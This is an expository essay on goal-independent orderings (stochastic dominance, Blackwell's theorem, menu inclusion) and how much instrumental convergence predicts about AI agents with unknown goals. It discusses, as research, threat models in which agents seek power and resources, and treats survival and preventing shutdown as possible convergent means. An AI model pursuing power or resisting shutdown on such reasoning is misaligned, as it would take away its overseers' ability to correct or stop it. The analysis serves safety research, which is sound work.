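# How much of an AI agent's behavior can be predicted from orderings that hold for every goal

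## Predicting an agent without knowing its goals, and how to score the prediction

A goal-independent ordering is a ranking of options that holds whatever the chooser wants, or at least for every chooser in some large class. Economists and statisticians use such orderings to compare investments, sources of information and sets of opportunities. AI safety researchers care about them because nobody can be sure what a future AI agent will want, and an ordering that holds for every goal would let an observer predict some of its choices anyway.

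Suppose an agent can take one of two free vouchers. The first covers a train to Lyon or Marseille, the second only a train to Lyon. The first is at least as good whatever the agent's goal, because the agent can do anything with it that it could do with the second. If the choice is instead between a voucher for Lyon only and one for Marseille only, no ordering that holds for every goal settles it, and an observer has to learn something about the agent's goals to predict the choice.

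### Outcomes, lotteries, goals and menus

An outcome is a full description of how things turn out, including everything an agent might care about. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. A goal is what an agent ultimately wants, and a utility function u represents it by giving each outcome a number. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of each outcome's probability times its utility. If an agent values being in Lyon at 1 and being at home at 0, a voucher that gets it to Lyon with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it at home has an expected utility of 0.9.

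A menu is the set of options, or of reachable lotteries, that an agent can choose from. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) builds menus out of decision trees, where the agent decides what happens at some branch points and chance decides at others. A strategy fixes what the agent does at each of its own branch points, so it yields one lottery over final outcomes. The menu at any point in the tree is the set of lotteries that some strategy would yield from there, and its value to an agent is the expected utility of the best lottery on it. An ordering can therefore rank whole situations as well as single lotteries. For example, the two-city voucher ranks above the Lyon voucher as a menu.

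All of this assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility. Tarsney calls that "undeniably a substantive assumption", but it concerns how well the agent pursues its goal, not what the goal is.

A goal-independent ordering puts option A above option B only if every utility function in a stated class gives A at least as much expected utility as B. If some functions in the class give A more expected utility and others give B more, the two options are unranked. Which options are ranked therefore depends on the class. The table compares four choices under three successively narrower classes.

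| Choice | All utility functions | All that increase in money | All that increase in money and dislike risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A free pick of 100 or 90 dollars, against 90 dollars | Ranked | Ranked | Ranked |
| 100 dollars for sure, against 90 dollars for sure | Unranked | Ranked | Ranked |
| 100 dollars for sure, against a coin toss for 200 dollars or nothing | Unranked | Unranked | Ranked |
| 100 dollars for sure, against a coin toss for 260 dollars or nothing | Unranked | Unranked | Unranked |

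The second row leaves 100 dollars and 90 dollars unranked, even though hardly anyone prefers 90, because the class of all utility functions includes that of an agent instructed to finish with exactly 90. (If the agent can throw ten dollars away, then 100 dollars is a menu that includes 90, and the choice belongs in the first row.) No two different lotteries can be ranked for that class. For any two different lotteries A and B, some outcome is more likely under B than under A, and an agent that cares only about that outcome prefers B. Only menus, and things that enlarge menus, can be ranked for every goal.

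Narrowing the class of goals lets the observer rank more choices, but it requires knowing more about the agent. An agent whose goal lies outside the class may also take the lower-ranked option without making a mistake. Assuming that the agent wants more money, for example, is modest for an investment fund but fairly bold for an AI system whose goals came from training.

### Why the question arises for AI

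Interest in this idea within AI goes back to 2008, when Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" would show certain tendencies, including modeling their own operation and improving themselves, unless someone explicitly counteracted them. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual form as the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that some means are useful for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The standard candidates are survival, resources, information, and keeping one's present goals. Gallow describes Bostrom as advising humility about a superintelligence's ends but not about its means.

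Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that Bostrom's formulation runs together two claims, that certain things would help with most goals and that most agents will pursue them. Money would help nearly everyone with something, but it does not follow that people would rob a bank if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. Part of the gap between the two claims disappears when outcomes are described completely. Robbing a bank brings money and also victims, so the robber's menu does not contain the lottery in which the agent stays home and nobody gets hurt. Neither menu includes the other, so the ordering does not rank them. The rest of the gap depends on whether agents in fact take the better option when there is one.

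Tarsney asks how much instrumental convergence lets anyone predict about an agent with unknown goals, and concludes that the thesis has some truth but may have little predictive use, since many pairs of situations stay unranked. Tarsney also remarks that most real choices involve tradeoffs, with each action closing off something that another leaves open, so one action's menu of options will rarely include everything on another's. This is a conjecture about how often such inclusion occurs, and checking it requires a set of cases to count.

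### Coverage, exclusion share and compliance

Coverage is the share of choices in which the ordering ranks one option above the rest. It depends on the options, the class of utility functions and which choices the observer counts, but not on what the agent does. The same ordering could have very different coverage for randomly generated pairs of lotteries, a household's decisions over a year and a software agent's steps.

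When a menu has more than two options, coverage alone doesn't measure how far an ordering narrows down the choice. Bouacida and Martin (2020), in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, describe two consumers choosing among A, B1 and B2. Neither has a settled preference between B1 and B2, but the first prefers A to both of them and the second prefers either of them to A. An ordering that captures these preferences ranks two of the three pairs for each consumer. It predicts that the first consumer will choose A, but for the second it only rules out A, leaving both B1 and B2 possible.

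The exclusion share records this kind of partial progress. It is the share of a menu's options that no goal in the class would make best. It can be above zero even when the ordering ranks no pair at all. Take the class of goals that increase in money and a menu with three items:

- 100 dollars for sure;
- a coin toss for 200 dollars or nothing;
- a lottery with a 20% chance of 200 dollars, a 50% chance of 100 and a 30% chance of nothing.

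If nothing has utility 0, 200 dollars has utility 1, and 100 dollars has utility t, between 0 and 1, then the sure 100 dollars is worth t, the coin toss 0.5, and the third option 0.2 + 0.5t. An agent with t near 1 prefers the third option to the coin toss, and an agent with t near 0 prefers it to the sure 100 dollars, so neither ranks above it for every agent. But the third option is never the best, because it loses by at least 0.05 to the coin toss when t is at most 0.5 and to the sure 100 dollars when t is at least 0.5. Coverage is zero and the exclusion share is one third.

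Compliance is the share of ranked choices in which the agent takes the higher-ranked option, and it can be measured only by observing the agent. The baseline on two-option menus is 50%, the compliance of an agent that tosses a coin. Compliance below 100% is not necessarily irrational. The agent with business in Lyon loses nothing by taking the Lyon-only voucher, since the ordering implies only that the larger menu is at least as good. An agent with false beliefs about the odds can also choose well given those beliefs, while an observer who knows the true odds counts the choice as non-compliant.

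### From the rates to a score

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 choices between two options, and an ordering ranks the options in 200 of them, a coverage of 20%. In those 200, the agent takes the higher-ranked option 95% of the time, so an observer who always predicts that option is right 190 times. The observer has to guess the other 800 by tossing a coin and gets about 400 right. The total is about 590, compared with about 500 for an observer who tosses a coin for every choice. The ordering therefore adds only about 90 correct predictions per 1,000 choices, even though the agent follows it 95% of the time when it applies.

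The economist Reinhard Selten (1989), in *Properties of a Measure of Predictive Success*, studied a way to score "area theories", which predict a set of possible results rather than a single one. A goal-independent ordering is an area theory because it rules out some options and permits the others. The measure is m = r − a, where r is the hit rate, the share of observations that fall inside the predicted set, and a is the area, the size of the predicted set relative to the set of all possible results.

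In the example, all 800 unranked choices count as hits because the ordering permits both options. Adding the 190 correct predictions gives 990 hits out of 1,000, so r = 0.99. The area is 0.5 for each ranked choice and 1 for each unranked choice, so a = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.90. The score is 0.99 − 0.90 = 0.09. The maximum, reached with perfect compliance, is 1 − 0.90 = 0.10, which is also the average exclusion share. An observer who knew the agent's goal and predicted all 1,000 choices correctly would have scored 0.50.

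The score of 0.09 matches the 90 extra correct guesses in 1,000 because, for two-option menus with coverage c and compliance k, both quantities equal c × (k − 0.5). Under this formula, raising compliance from 95% to 100% would lift the score from 0.09 to 0.10, while doubling coverage to 40% would lift it to 0.18.

Selten compares the difference r − a with two alternatives, r/a and (r − a)/(1 − a), and gives axioms that single out the difference. There is a simpler reason here to prefer the difference to (r − a)/(1 − a), which is 0.9 in the example. With two-option menus, (r − a)/(1 − a) always equals 2k − 1, which doesn't depend on coverage, so an ordering that ranked one choice in a thousand would score as well as one with the same k that ranked them all.

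Economists had already faced the problem of a theory that almost never fails because it forbids almost nothing. Revealed preference tests check whether a consumer's purchases are consistent with maximizing some utility function, and consumers often pass. Beatty and Crawford (2010), in *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand*, asked whether this was a triumph for economic theory or a sign that "almost anything goes". They applied Selten's measure to a large panel of Spanish consumers and concluded that it can radically change the verdict on the theory. Crawford and De Rock (2013), in *Empirical Revealed Preference*, explain that a high pass rate is weak evidence if the set of permitted behaviors is so large that consumers could hardly have failed. For example, a hit rate of 0.99 is much less impressive if random choice would have scored 0.90.

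Incomplete orderings can score well. Bouacida and Martin tested one that places x above y if a person sometimes chose x when y was available and never chose y when x was available. Among students whose choices between payment plans were inconsistent, it scored 0.46 on average, out of a possible 0.58. Among shoppers in a grocery panel, it scored 0.95 out of 0.96. But the ordering came from each person's own choices, so it already contained a good deal of information about what that person wanted. The scores are a fair indication of how well an observer can predict an agent after watching it for a while, but they are no evidence about an agent whose goals are unknown.

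The score also depends on whether each choice is scored separately or a whole record of choices is scored as one unit. Polisson, Quah and Renou (2017), in *Revealed preferences over risk and uncertainty*, used data from an experiment in which 93 students each divided a budget between two risky assets 50 times. They treated each student's 50 decisions as a single observation and checked whether one utility function that respects first-order stochastic dominance could account for all of them. (A has first-order dominance over B if, for every amount of money, A offers at least as high a chance of getting that amount or more.) Only 4 students passed the exact test. When the test allowed for inefficiency of up to a tenth of the budget, 63 passed, about 68%. Random choices would practically never pass even this looser test, so the area is close to zero and the score is close to the pass rate. If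 the 1,000 choices above were scored in the same all-or-nothing way, the agent would fail, because it departed from the ordering ten times. The single choice is the better unit for measuring how many choices an ordering predicts.

A count gives a trivial choice the same weight as an important one, whatever the unit. Tarsney points out that a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be enough to alarm someone worried about catastrophe. An ordering with 1% coverage could still matter a great deal if that 1% included the choice between accepting shutdown and preventing it.

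## Theorems on the comparisons every goal agrees about

For several important classes of utility functions, a theorem gives a short test for whether an ordering ranks two options, so an observer doesn't have to check each of the infinitely many functions in the class. These theorems also show which parts of the case for instrumental convergence are solid and what each part assumes.

### First-order dominance

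Take three lotteries that pay 0, 10 or 20 dollars.

| Lottery | Chance of 0 | Chance of 10 | Chance of 20 | Chance of at least 10 | Average payoff, capped at 10 | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 8 | 13 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 7 | 11 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 9 | 13 |

Lottery A is more likely than lottery B to pay at least 10 dollars and more likely to pay 20, so A first-order dominates B. The theorem is that A first-order dominates B if and only if every utility function that never decreases in money gives A at least as much expected utility as B. The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) defines first-order dominance by this agreement among utility functions and gives the comparison of chances as an equivalent condition.

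To see why dominance leads to agreement, think of the agent as collecting utility in steps. It starts with u(0), gains u(10) − u(0) if the lottery pays at least 10, and gains a further u(20) − u(10) if the lottery pays 20. The expected utility of A is therefore

u(0) + 0.8 × [u(10) − u(0)] + 0.5 × [u(20) − u(10)].

For B, the two chances are 0.7 and 0.4. If an agent wants more money, neither bracket is negative, so raising either chance cannot lower the total. A's advantage is 0.1 × [u(20) − u(0)].

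For the other direction, suppose that A had a lower chance than B of paying at least 20 dollars. An agent that cares only about getting at least 20 dollars would then prefer B. That agent belongs to the class, so a lower chance at even one amount is enough to break the agreement.

Dominance can also be described without utility. Suppose an agent will draw one of ten numbered tickets. Lottery A pays nothing on tickets 1 and 2, 10 dollars on tickets 3 to 5, and 20 dollars on the rest. Lottery B pays nothing on tickets 1 to 3, 10 dollars on tickets 4 to 6, and 20 dollars on the rest. A pays more than B on tickets 3 and 6 and the same on the other eight. Russell explains in *Fixing Stochastic Dominance* that, when real numbers can represent the outcomes, one lottery dominates another exactly when the two can be lined up like this, so that the first never pays less than the second.

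The test is less reliable when agents care about several things at once. Russell imagines a writer who wants good coffee and a quiet room. The first café offers both two thirds of the time and is closed the other third. The second offers both a third of the time, only coffee a third of the time, and only quiet a third of the time. For each of the four possible outcomes, the first café has at least as high a chance of something at least that good. Yet a writer who values both at 1, either alone at 0.9 and neither at 0 gets an expected value of 0.67 from the first café and 0.93 from the second. The correct test also compares the chances of getting *at least one* of the two things, which are two thirds at the first café and 1 at the second. An observer who skipped that comparison would count the choice as ranked when it isn't, and would overstate coverage.

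### Second-order dominance

First-order dominance doesn't rank D and A, because D has a higher chance of paying at least 10 dollars and a lower chance of paying 20. D's advantage in expected utility is

0.1 × [u(10) − u(0)] − 0.1 × [u(20) − u(10)].

D has a higher expected utility than A when the first ten dollars are worth more to the agent than the second ten, which is what disliking risk means here. If u(0) = 0 and u(20) = 1, an agent with u(10) = 0.7 gets 0.75 from D and 0.71 from A, while an agent with u(10) = 0.3 gets 0.55 from D and 0.59 from A.

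D has second-order dominance over A if every agent that wants more money and dislikes risk gets at least as much expected utility from D. The test uses capped averages. Pick a ceiling, count every payoff above it as if it equalled the ceiling, and take the average. D dominates A if D's capped average is at least as high for every ceiling. With a ceiling of 10 the averages are 9 and 8, and with a ceiling of 20 they are both 13. (For lotteries with these three payoffs, no other ceiling needs checking.)

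The proof builds utility functions out of capped payoffs. Suppose each of the first ten dollars is worth s and each of the next ten is worth t, with s ≥ t ≥ 0. If u(0) = 0, the agent's utility is (s − t) times the payoff capped at 10, plus t times the payoff capped at 20. Both weights are non-negative, so a lottery with higher capped averages also has higher expected utility. Conversely, each capped payoff is itself the utility function of a possible agent, one that stops caring about money at the ceiling. If D had a lower capped average than A at any ceiling, the agent with that utility function would prefer A.

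D and A differ only in risk. Five of D's ten tickets pay 10 dollars. Changing one of those five to pay nothing and another to pay 20 turns D into A and keeps the average at 13. For lotteries with equal averages, second-order dominance holds exactly when a series of spreads like this turns the higher-ranked lottery into the lower-ranked one.

D also first-order dominates B, so first-order dominance ranks two of the three pairs, and second-order dominance ranks all three. The ranking of the third pair depends on the agent disliking risk in money. An agent that needs a 20-dollar part and has no use for 10 dollars should take A.

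### Blackwell's theorem and why noise never helps

If an agent values information only as a guide to other choices, an observer who wants to rank two signals for every goal has to consider every decision in which the agent might use them.

Suppose that a prize is equally likely to be in a left or a right box, and the agent may open one. One available signal names the correct side 80% of the time and another names it 70% of the time. An agent with the 80% signal can manufacture the 70% signal by rolling a die and reversing the report whenever it rolls a six. The altered report is correct if the original was right and the agent left it alone, or if the original was wrong and the agent reversed it:

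0.8 × 5/6 + 0.2 × 1/6 = 0.7.

So the agent can use the 80% signal and a die to do anything it could do with the 70% signal, with the same chance of each result. It can also do better by not rolling the die. Noise in the signal never helps, because the agent could add the same noise itself.

The statistician David Blackwell proved in 1951 that this is the only way for one signal to be better than another for everyone. Paxton (2026), in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, states the theorem as the equivalence of three conditions on signals P and Q:

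- Q is P with noise added, which economists call a garbling of P.
- Every decision strategy that an agent can carry out with Q, it can also carry out with P.
- Every agent does at least as well with P as with Q, whatever its prior beliefs and whatever it loses from mistakes.

The die argument shows that the first condition implies the other two. Surprisingly, the converse also holds. If no added noise would turn P into Q, some agent does strictly better with Q than with P in some decision.

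"At least as well" allows for ties. If the prize is in the left box with probability 0.9, the agent should open the left box even when the 80% signal points right, because the signal wrongly points right with probability 0.18 and correctly points right with probability 0.08. Neither signal can then improve the agent's choice, so taking the 70% signal wouldn't be a mistake.

Many pairs of signals are unranked, such as these two tests for a fault in a machine. The sensitive test detects 90% of faults but raises a false alarm on 40% of sound machines. The cautious test detects 60% of faults and raises a false alarm on 10% of sound machines. For cases with just two possible states, like this one, *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2020) describes the ranking in terms of errors. Signal P ranks above signal Q if, for every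 rule for acting on Q, some rule for acting on P has no more errors of either kind.

On a graph of detection rate against false-alarm rate, an agent that never stops a machine is at the bottom left corner, and one that stops every machine is at the top right. By sometimes following a test and sometimes ignoring it, the agent can reach any point on the straight lines joining those corners to the test's own point. These lines give each test a curve with a single bend. At 10% false alarms, the cautious test's curve is at 60% detection and the sensitive test's is at 22.5%. At 40% false alarms, the cautious test's curve is at about 73% and the sensitive test's is at 90%. The curves cross at about 31% false alarms and 69% detection, so an agent with only one of the tests cannot reproduce the results of the other.

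Agents with different losses will disagree about these tests. Suppose that half the machines are faulty. An agent that loses 2 from a missed fault and 1 from a false alarm has an average loss of 0.30 with the sensitive test and 0.45 with the cautious one. For an agent that loses 1 from a missed fault and 2 from a false alarm, the averages are swapped.

Mu and colleagues call the Blackwell order demanding, especially when each source provides only one observation. They show that repeated observations can rank two sources that a single observation leaves unranked. For nearly all pairs with two states, this happens when one source is higher on every Rényi divergence, a family of measures of informativeness. An agent that can easily repeat its measurements may therefore face more ranked choices than an agent that can measure only once. Repetition doesn't help with the two machine tests, because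 swapping "faulty" and "sound" turns each test into the other. Any argument that many runs of the first beat many runs of the second would therefore also prove the reverse.

### Menu inclusion and interiority

Tarsney builds menus of lotteries from decision trees. With three possible outcomes, each lottery can be drawn as a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty of one outcome, and a menu is a region of that triangle. The agent can randomize between strategies, so the region is convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points.

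Menu inclusion ranks one menu above another if the first menu's region contains all of the second's and more. A stricter relation, which Tarsney calls interiority, also requires that the smaller region not touch the larger one's edge, so that the larger region extends beyond it in every direction.

Tarsney then asks what a "random agent" would choose. Its utilities come from some probability distribution that treats all outcomes alike, gives a positive chance to every region of possible utility functions, and gives no chance to complete indifference. The agent picks at random when two options tie. Two results hold for every such distribution:

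- Proposition 1: if one menu includes another and more, a random agent is more likely to choose the larger menu than the smaller.
- Proposition 2: if the smaller menu lies in the interior of the larger, a random agent chooses the larger with probability 1.

If q is the chance that the agent strictly prefers something on the larger menu, it chooses that menu with probability q + (1 − q)/2. For example, if we leave aside agents that like Lyon and Marseille equally, q is one half for the choice between a voucher for either city and a voucher for Lyon only. The agent then takes the two-city voucher 75% of the time, so agents that never make a mistake could show only 75% compliance on this choice.

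For Proposition 2, suppose the smaller menu contains only the lottery that gives each of three outcomes a chance of one third. On the larger menu, the agent can also move up to 0.1 probability from any outcome to any other. Every agent that isn't indifferent gains by moving 0.1 from its worst outcome to its best. The general proof works the same way, because interiority always leaves room to shift a little probability toward outcomes the agent prefers.

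But interiority fails whenever the smaller menu contains a lottery that gives some outcome zero probability. Such a lottery lies on the edge of the triangle, and there are no lotteries outside the triangle, so no menu can extend beyond it in every direction. The Lyon voucher is an example, because it guarantees Lyon.

The proof of Proposition 1 uses the separating-hyperplane theorem to show that q is above zero. At least one lottery is on the larger menu but not on the smaller. Since the smaller region is convex and includes its own edge, a straight line across the triangle can separate this extra lottery from the whole smaller menu. (With more outcomes, the line becomes a flat surface called a hyperplane.) Expected utility is a sum of probabilities times fixed numbers, so lotteries of equal expected utility lie along straight lines, and any straight line across the triangle is a line of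 equal expected utility for some utility function. For the separating line, we can choose this function so that expected utility increases toward the extra lottery. An agent with that goal strictly prefers the extra lottery to everything on the smaller menu, and still would if its utilities changed slightly. A whole region of goals therefore shares the preference, and the distribution gives every region a positive chance, so q is above zero.

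The same argument applies to Blackwell's theorem. The convex set now contains the joint probability distributions over states and actions that an agent can produce with a signal, instead of lotteries over outcomes. If an agent can produce some distribution with signal Q but not with signal P, a hyperplane separates that distribution from everything the agent can produce with P. The slopes of the hyperplane are the payoffs of a decision in which Q is worth strictly more than P. *Comparing experiments in discounted problems* (2024) extends this argument to agents that act many times and discount the future. The argument also applies to stochastic dominance, except that it uses only the hyperplanes that correspond to goals in the class being considered. Dominance can therefore rank two single lotteries when menu inclusion cannot.

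### Survival, free information and resources

Tarsney uses inclusion and interiority to derive three of the usual candidates for instrumental convergence. Each derivation relies on an idealization, and some of these idealizations are much easier to accept than others.

A destroyed agent can't do anything, so its menu shrinks to a single lottery. If a surviving agent could get that same lottery by remaining idle, its menu would contain the destroyed agent's lottery, usually in the interior. This assumes that an idle agent and a destroyed one leave the world with the same prospects, which may not be true. An idle agent still occupies its hardware, and its operators might hold back a replacement for as long as it runs. An agent whose goal depends on that replacement then can't get what it wants by surviving and doing nothing. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives the extreme case of an agent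 whose only goal is to end its own existence and which can do so immediately.

**Free information.** Suppose that an agent can look at some evidence before it acts. It could still take the same action whatever it sees, and averaged over everything it might see, this gives the same lottery as taking that action without looking. Looking first therefore removes none of the agent's options. This is closely related to a theorem published by the statistician I. J. Good in the 1960s, which says that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that maximizes it. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) contains a short proof. For each possible observation, the best action is at least as good as any action fixed in advance, and averaging over the observations preserves the inequality. The paper describes the result as a simple case of Blackwell's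 theorem, which makes sense because having no information is like having a signal that is all noise.

The guarantee holds only if the information is free. *Held-out evidence resolves follow-up measurement decisions in biological screens* (2026), a paper on when a laboratory should pay for another measurement, gives the same reason for the guarantee, that an informed agent can ignore what it learns. Even perfect information is worth nothing if the same action is best in every state, so any cost makes its net value negative.

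*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists three other conditions for Good's theorem: the agent's actions don't affect how likely the different states are, the agent will later carry out the plan it makes now, and its beliefs are ordinary probabilities. The theorem can also fail when other people respond to the agent becoming informed.

Gallow describes a case in which an agent that wants only paperclips would give some up to remain ignorant. Yesterday, people analyzed the agent's program and predicted, without error, whether it would hand over one paperclip at the end. If they predicted that it would, they gave it 100 in advance. The agent can now give up 90 paperclips to avoid hearing the prediction. If it hears the prediction, it will have no reason to hand over the paperclip, so the predictors will have predicted a refusal and given it nothing. If it stays ignorant and treats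 its choice as evidence about the prediction, as evidential decision theory recommends, it hands over the paperclip and finishes with 100 − 90 − 1 = 9. The numbers are contrived, but developers can study and test an AI agent before it acts, so its choices could well be correlated with what people have already done.

**Resources.** Money, energy and computing power seem to help with almost anything, so Tarsney suggests that acquiring them improves an agent's options for every outcome. That would make resources the strongest of the three cases, but Tarsney acknowledges that it also takes the most idealization. More money would have to improve the agent's best chance at *every* outcome, including those in which it stays poor or nobody notices it. An agent that throws the money away may still have the attention that came with it. Gallow adds that a larger set of options takes longer to think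 through and may provoke resentment and competition.

Of the three theorems, the one about free information seems to depend least on idealized assumptions. An agent that loses almost nothing by reading a file, and whose reading nobody reacts to, comes close to satisfying the theorem's conditions. Real choices about survival or resources that come as close are harder to find.

### Whether the results are tautologies

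Gallow objects that the right definition of power makes it too easy to prove that power is useful. If power means being able to pursue your ends effectively without giving anything up, then of course it is useful. Birthday candles that you could have without giving anything up are useful in the same sense, but nobody concludes that a superintelligent machine will collect candles.

Tarsney agrees that the two propositions are elementary but replies that they also bear on choices in which gaining power has a downside. Suppose an agent can either keep the smaller menu or take a gamble that gives some bad outcome with probability p and the larger menu with probability 1 − p. Under interiority, every agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will take the gamble if p is small enough, whereas under plain inclusion only some will.

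In the example with chances of one third, moving 0.1 of probability from the worst outcome to the best gains the agent a tenth of the difference in value between them. The agent can't lose more than that whole difference if the bad outcome happens, so every such agent should accept any risk below 10%, whatever its goal. By contrast, an agent that prefers Lyon and already holds the Lyon voucher wouldn't accept even a one-in-a-million risk to add Marseille.

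I think this is a good answer to the example of the candles.

 

Access to free candles adds only options that involve candles, so only agents with some use for candles would give something up for it. Every agent would give something up for a resource that added options of every kind.

The objection still applies to how much an agent might give up for the larger menu. That amount depends on how far the larger menu extends beyond the smaller one, which the theorems don't specify for any real choice. Gallow also points out that what counts as a drawback depends on what the agent wants, so anyone who assumes that a very capable agent could gain power with few drawbacks is already assuming something about its goals. Because inclusion and interiority will rarely rank real options, Tarsney also studies looser relations that ignore which particular outcomes a menu contains.

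### Testing for an option that no goal makes best

An observer can find the options that count toward the exclusion share by checking, for each option, whether some mixture of the others dominates it.

The earlier menu offered 100 dollars for sure, a coin toss for 200 dollars or nothing, and a third lottery that was never the best, with a 20% chance of 200 dollars, a 50% chance of 100 and a 30% chance of nothing. If the agent flips a fair coin to choose between the first two, it has a 25% chance of 200 dollars, a 50% chance of 100 and a 25% chance of nothing. This mixture first-order dominates the third lottery, although neither of the first two options does so alone.

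The test works because a mixture's expected utility is the average of its parts' expected utilities. If the mixture beats an option, at least one of its parts must too, though which part can vary with the goal. The converse also follows from separating hyperplanes. If no mixture dominates an option, that option is best, perhaps in a tie, for some goal that increases in money. Searching for the mixture is a linear programming problem, which computers solve quickly even for large menus. For agents that also dislike risk, the same search works with capped averages in place of chances.

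When the class contains every goal, no lottery dominates a different one, and an option is the unique best for some goal unless it is equivalent to a mixture of the others. Gallow gives an example in which the agent has one act for each possible world that is certain to bring that world about, plus one uncertain act that might lead to any of them. Unless the agent is indifferent among all the worlds, at least one certain act is strictly better than the uncertain one. With three worlds, setting aside indifferent agents, the uncertain act is the only one of the four acts excluded, so the exclusion share is one quarter.

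This depends on how much the description of a world includes. Gallow calls a decision a "grand world" decision if no world could result from two different acts, for example because each world includes a record of what the agent did. The uncertain act then leads to its own worlds, in which the agent didn't know what was coming, and an agent might like those best. Gallow proves that in any such decision, each act is the unique best under infinitely many desires, so the exclusion share is zero. Gallow also argues that real agents face decisions of this kind.

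Menu inclusion has the same weakness. If outcomes record which voucher the agent used, the two-city voucher can't produce the outcome of traveling to Lyon on a Lyon-only voucher, so neither menu includes the other. To keep the ranking, the observer has to assume that the agent doesn't care how it reached an outcome. That assumption excludes agents that are averse to power-seeking itself, and Tarsney accepts that allowing for them would probably mean giving up the certainty in Proposition 2.

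## Theorems on what stays unranked, and the weaker claim about most goals

When goals are unrestricted, no ordering of two different lotteries holds for every goal. Gallow proves that whenever acts A and B have different expected consequences, infinitely many goals favor A and infinitely many favor B. Some set of outcomes must be more likely under A than under B. Suppose its probability is 0.6 under A and 0.5 under B, and an agent gives utility x to every outcome in the set and a lower utility y to every other outcome. The agent then prefers A by 0.1 × (x − y), and this is true for infinitely many choices of x and y. Swapping x and y gives infinitely many goals that favor B.

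Any goal can be reversed by multiplying all its utilities by −1. An agent that preferred A to B then prefers B to A by exactly as much. Dominance can rank options for goals that increase in money because that class excludes the reversed goals.

Reversing a goal doesn't change the ranking of two menus when one includes the other, because the agent with the reversed goal picks something else from the larger menu.

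### Goals about whole histories

Even the ranking of menus depends on the assumption that the agent doesn't care how it reached an outcome. Without that assumption, any behavior is consistent with maximizing expected utility.

If an outcome is a complete history, including everything the agent did, then any behavior maximizes some utility function. For example, if an agent makes 100 yes-or-no choices in any pattern, we can assign utility 1 to every history with exactly that pattern and 0 to every other history. Only the agent's actual behavior then maximizes utility. By this standard, a robot that only twitches is a perfect maximizer, and so is an agent that always takes the smaller of two vouchers. But this utility function is useless for prediction, because an observer can write it down only after learning what the agent does. Gallow's proof that any act can be the unique best in a "grand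 world" decision uses the same construction for a single choice.

Coarser descriptions do exclude some behavior. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies agents whose goals attach to states of the environment instead of histories. Suppose an agent can stay in either of two rooms or move back and forth, and its reward in each period depends only on which room it is in. If one room gives more reward, the agent should go there and stay. If both give the same reward, moving back and forth is no better than staying put. No assignment of rewards to rooms makes constant movement between them the unique best plan, although a utility function over histories easily could.

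Whether every behavior is best for some goal therefore depends on what the observer allows goals to be about. Gallow argues for the finer description, which includes the agent's own acts, when the question is whether an AI system would harm people. An agent that wants to calculate digits of π might prefer not to interrupt its calculations to repurpose humanity's atoms, and a description that leaves out the agent's own acts rules out that preference.

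This is a fair warning, but the most detailed description would also rule out predictions that nobody doubts. Someone who predicts that a shopper will pay 2 dollars instead of 3 for the same tin of beans assumes that the shopper has no particular desire to pay 3. Such an assumption is about a particular agent and can be true or false. It is probably safe for a delivery robot choosing between two identical elevators, but much less safe for an agent whose developers trained it to refuse certain acts regardless of what they would achieve.

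Even with coarse outcomes, inclusion and interiority will "rarely if ever", as Tarsney puts it, rank a real agent's options. They may still describe some real choices approximately, but an observer who wants to predict more than a few choices needs a weaker condition than agreement among all goals.

### What most goals favor

A voucher for Lyon or Marseille and a voucher for Nice are unranked, because an agent may care only about Nice. But an observer who knows nothing about the agent has no reason to think it prefers Nice to the other two cities. If each city is equally likely to be the agent's favorite, and there are no ties, the agent takes the two-city voucher with probability 2/3.

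This assumes permutation symmetry, which means that every permutation of a goal is as likely as the original. A permutation reassigns the same utilities to different outcomes, for example by swapping the utilities of Lyon and Nice. Tarsney's random agents satisfy this symmetry by definition. It is also the basis of a looser relation between menus, called permuted inclusion. One menu ranks above a second if some relabeling of the outcomes would turn the second into part of the first. For example, relabeling Nice as Lyon makes the Nice voucher part of the two-city voucher.

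Permuted inclusion ranks many more pairs than inclusion does. With ten cities, there are 1,023 possible vouchers that cover at least one city, and 522,753 pairs of vouchers. Inclusion ranks about 11% of the pairs. Permuted inclusion ranks any two vouchers that cover different numbers of cities, which is about 82% of the pairs.

Permuted inclusion isn't a goal-independent ordering, because an agent that takes the lower-ranked voucher may be doing exactly what its goal requires. The prediction can also be very weak. If one voucher covers five cities and another covers four different ones, the agent's favorite of the nine is on the larger voucher with probability 5/9, so always predicting the larger voucher is right only 56% of the time.

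Sometimes even that small advantage disappears. Tarsney's Proposition 3 states that a random agent is *at least as likely* to choose the higher-ranked menu under permuted inclusion, but not always more likely. The first half follows from symmetry. A menu and its relabeled copy have equal chances of containing the better lottery, and adding further lotteries to the copy can't make it worse. For the second half, Tarsney gives an example with three outcomes:

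- Going up gives outcome 1 a probability of 1/2, outcome 2 a probability of 1/3, and outcome 3 a probability of 1/6.
- Going down lets the agent choose between two lotteries with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, or 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6.

Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the upper lottery into one of the two lower ones, so going down ranks higher. Yet every agent that prefers one of these outcomes to the other goes up if it prefers outcome 1 and down if it prefers outcome 2. The extra lower lottery gives outcome 2 a higher probability, so it benefits only agents that would go down without it.

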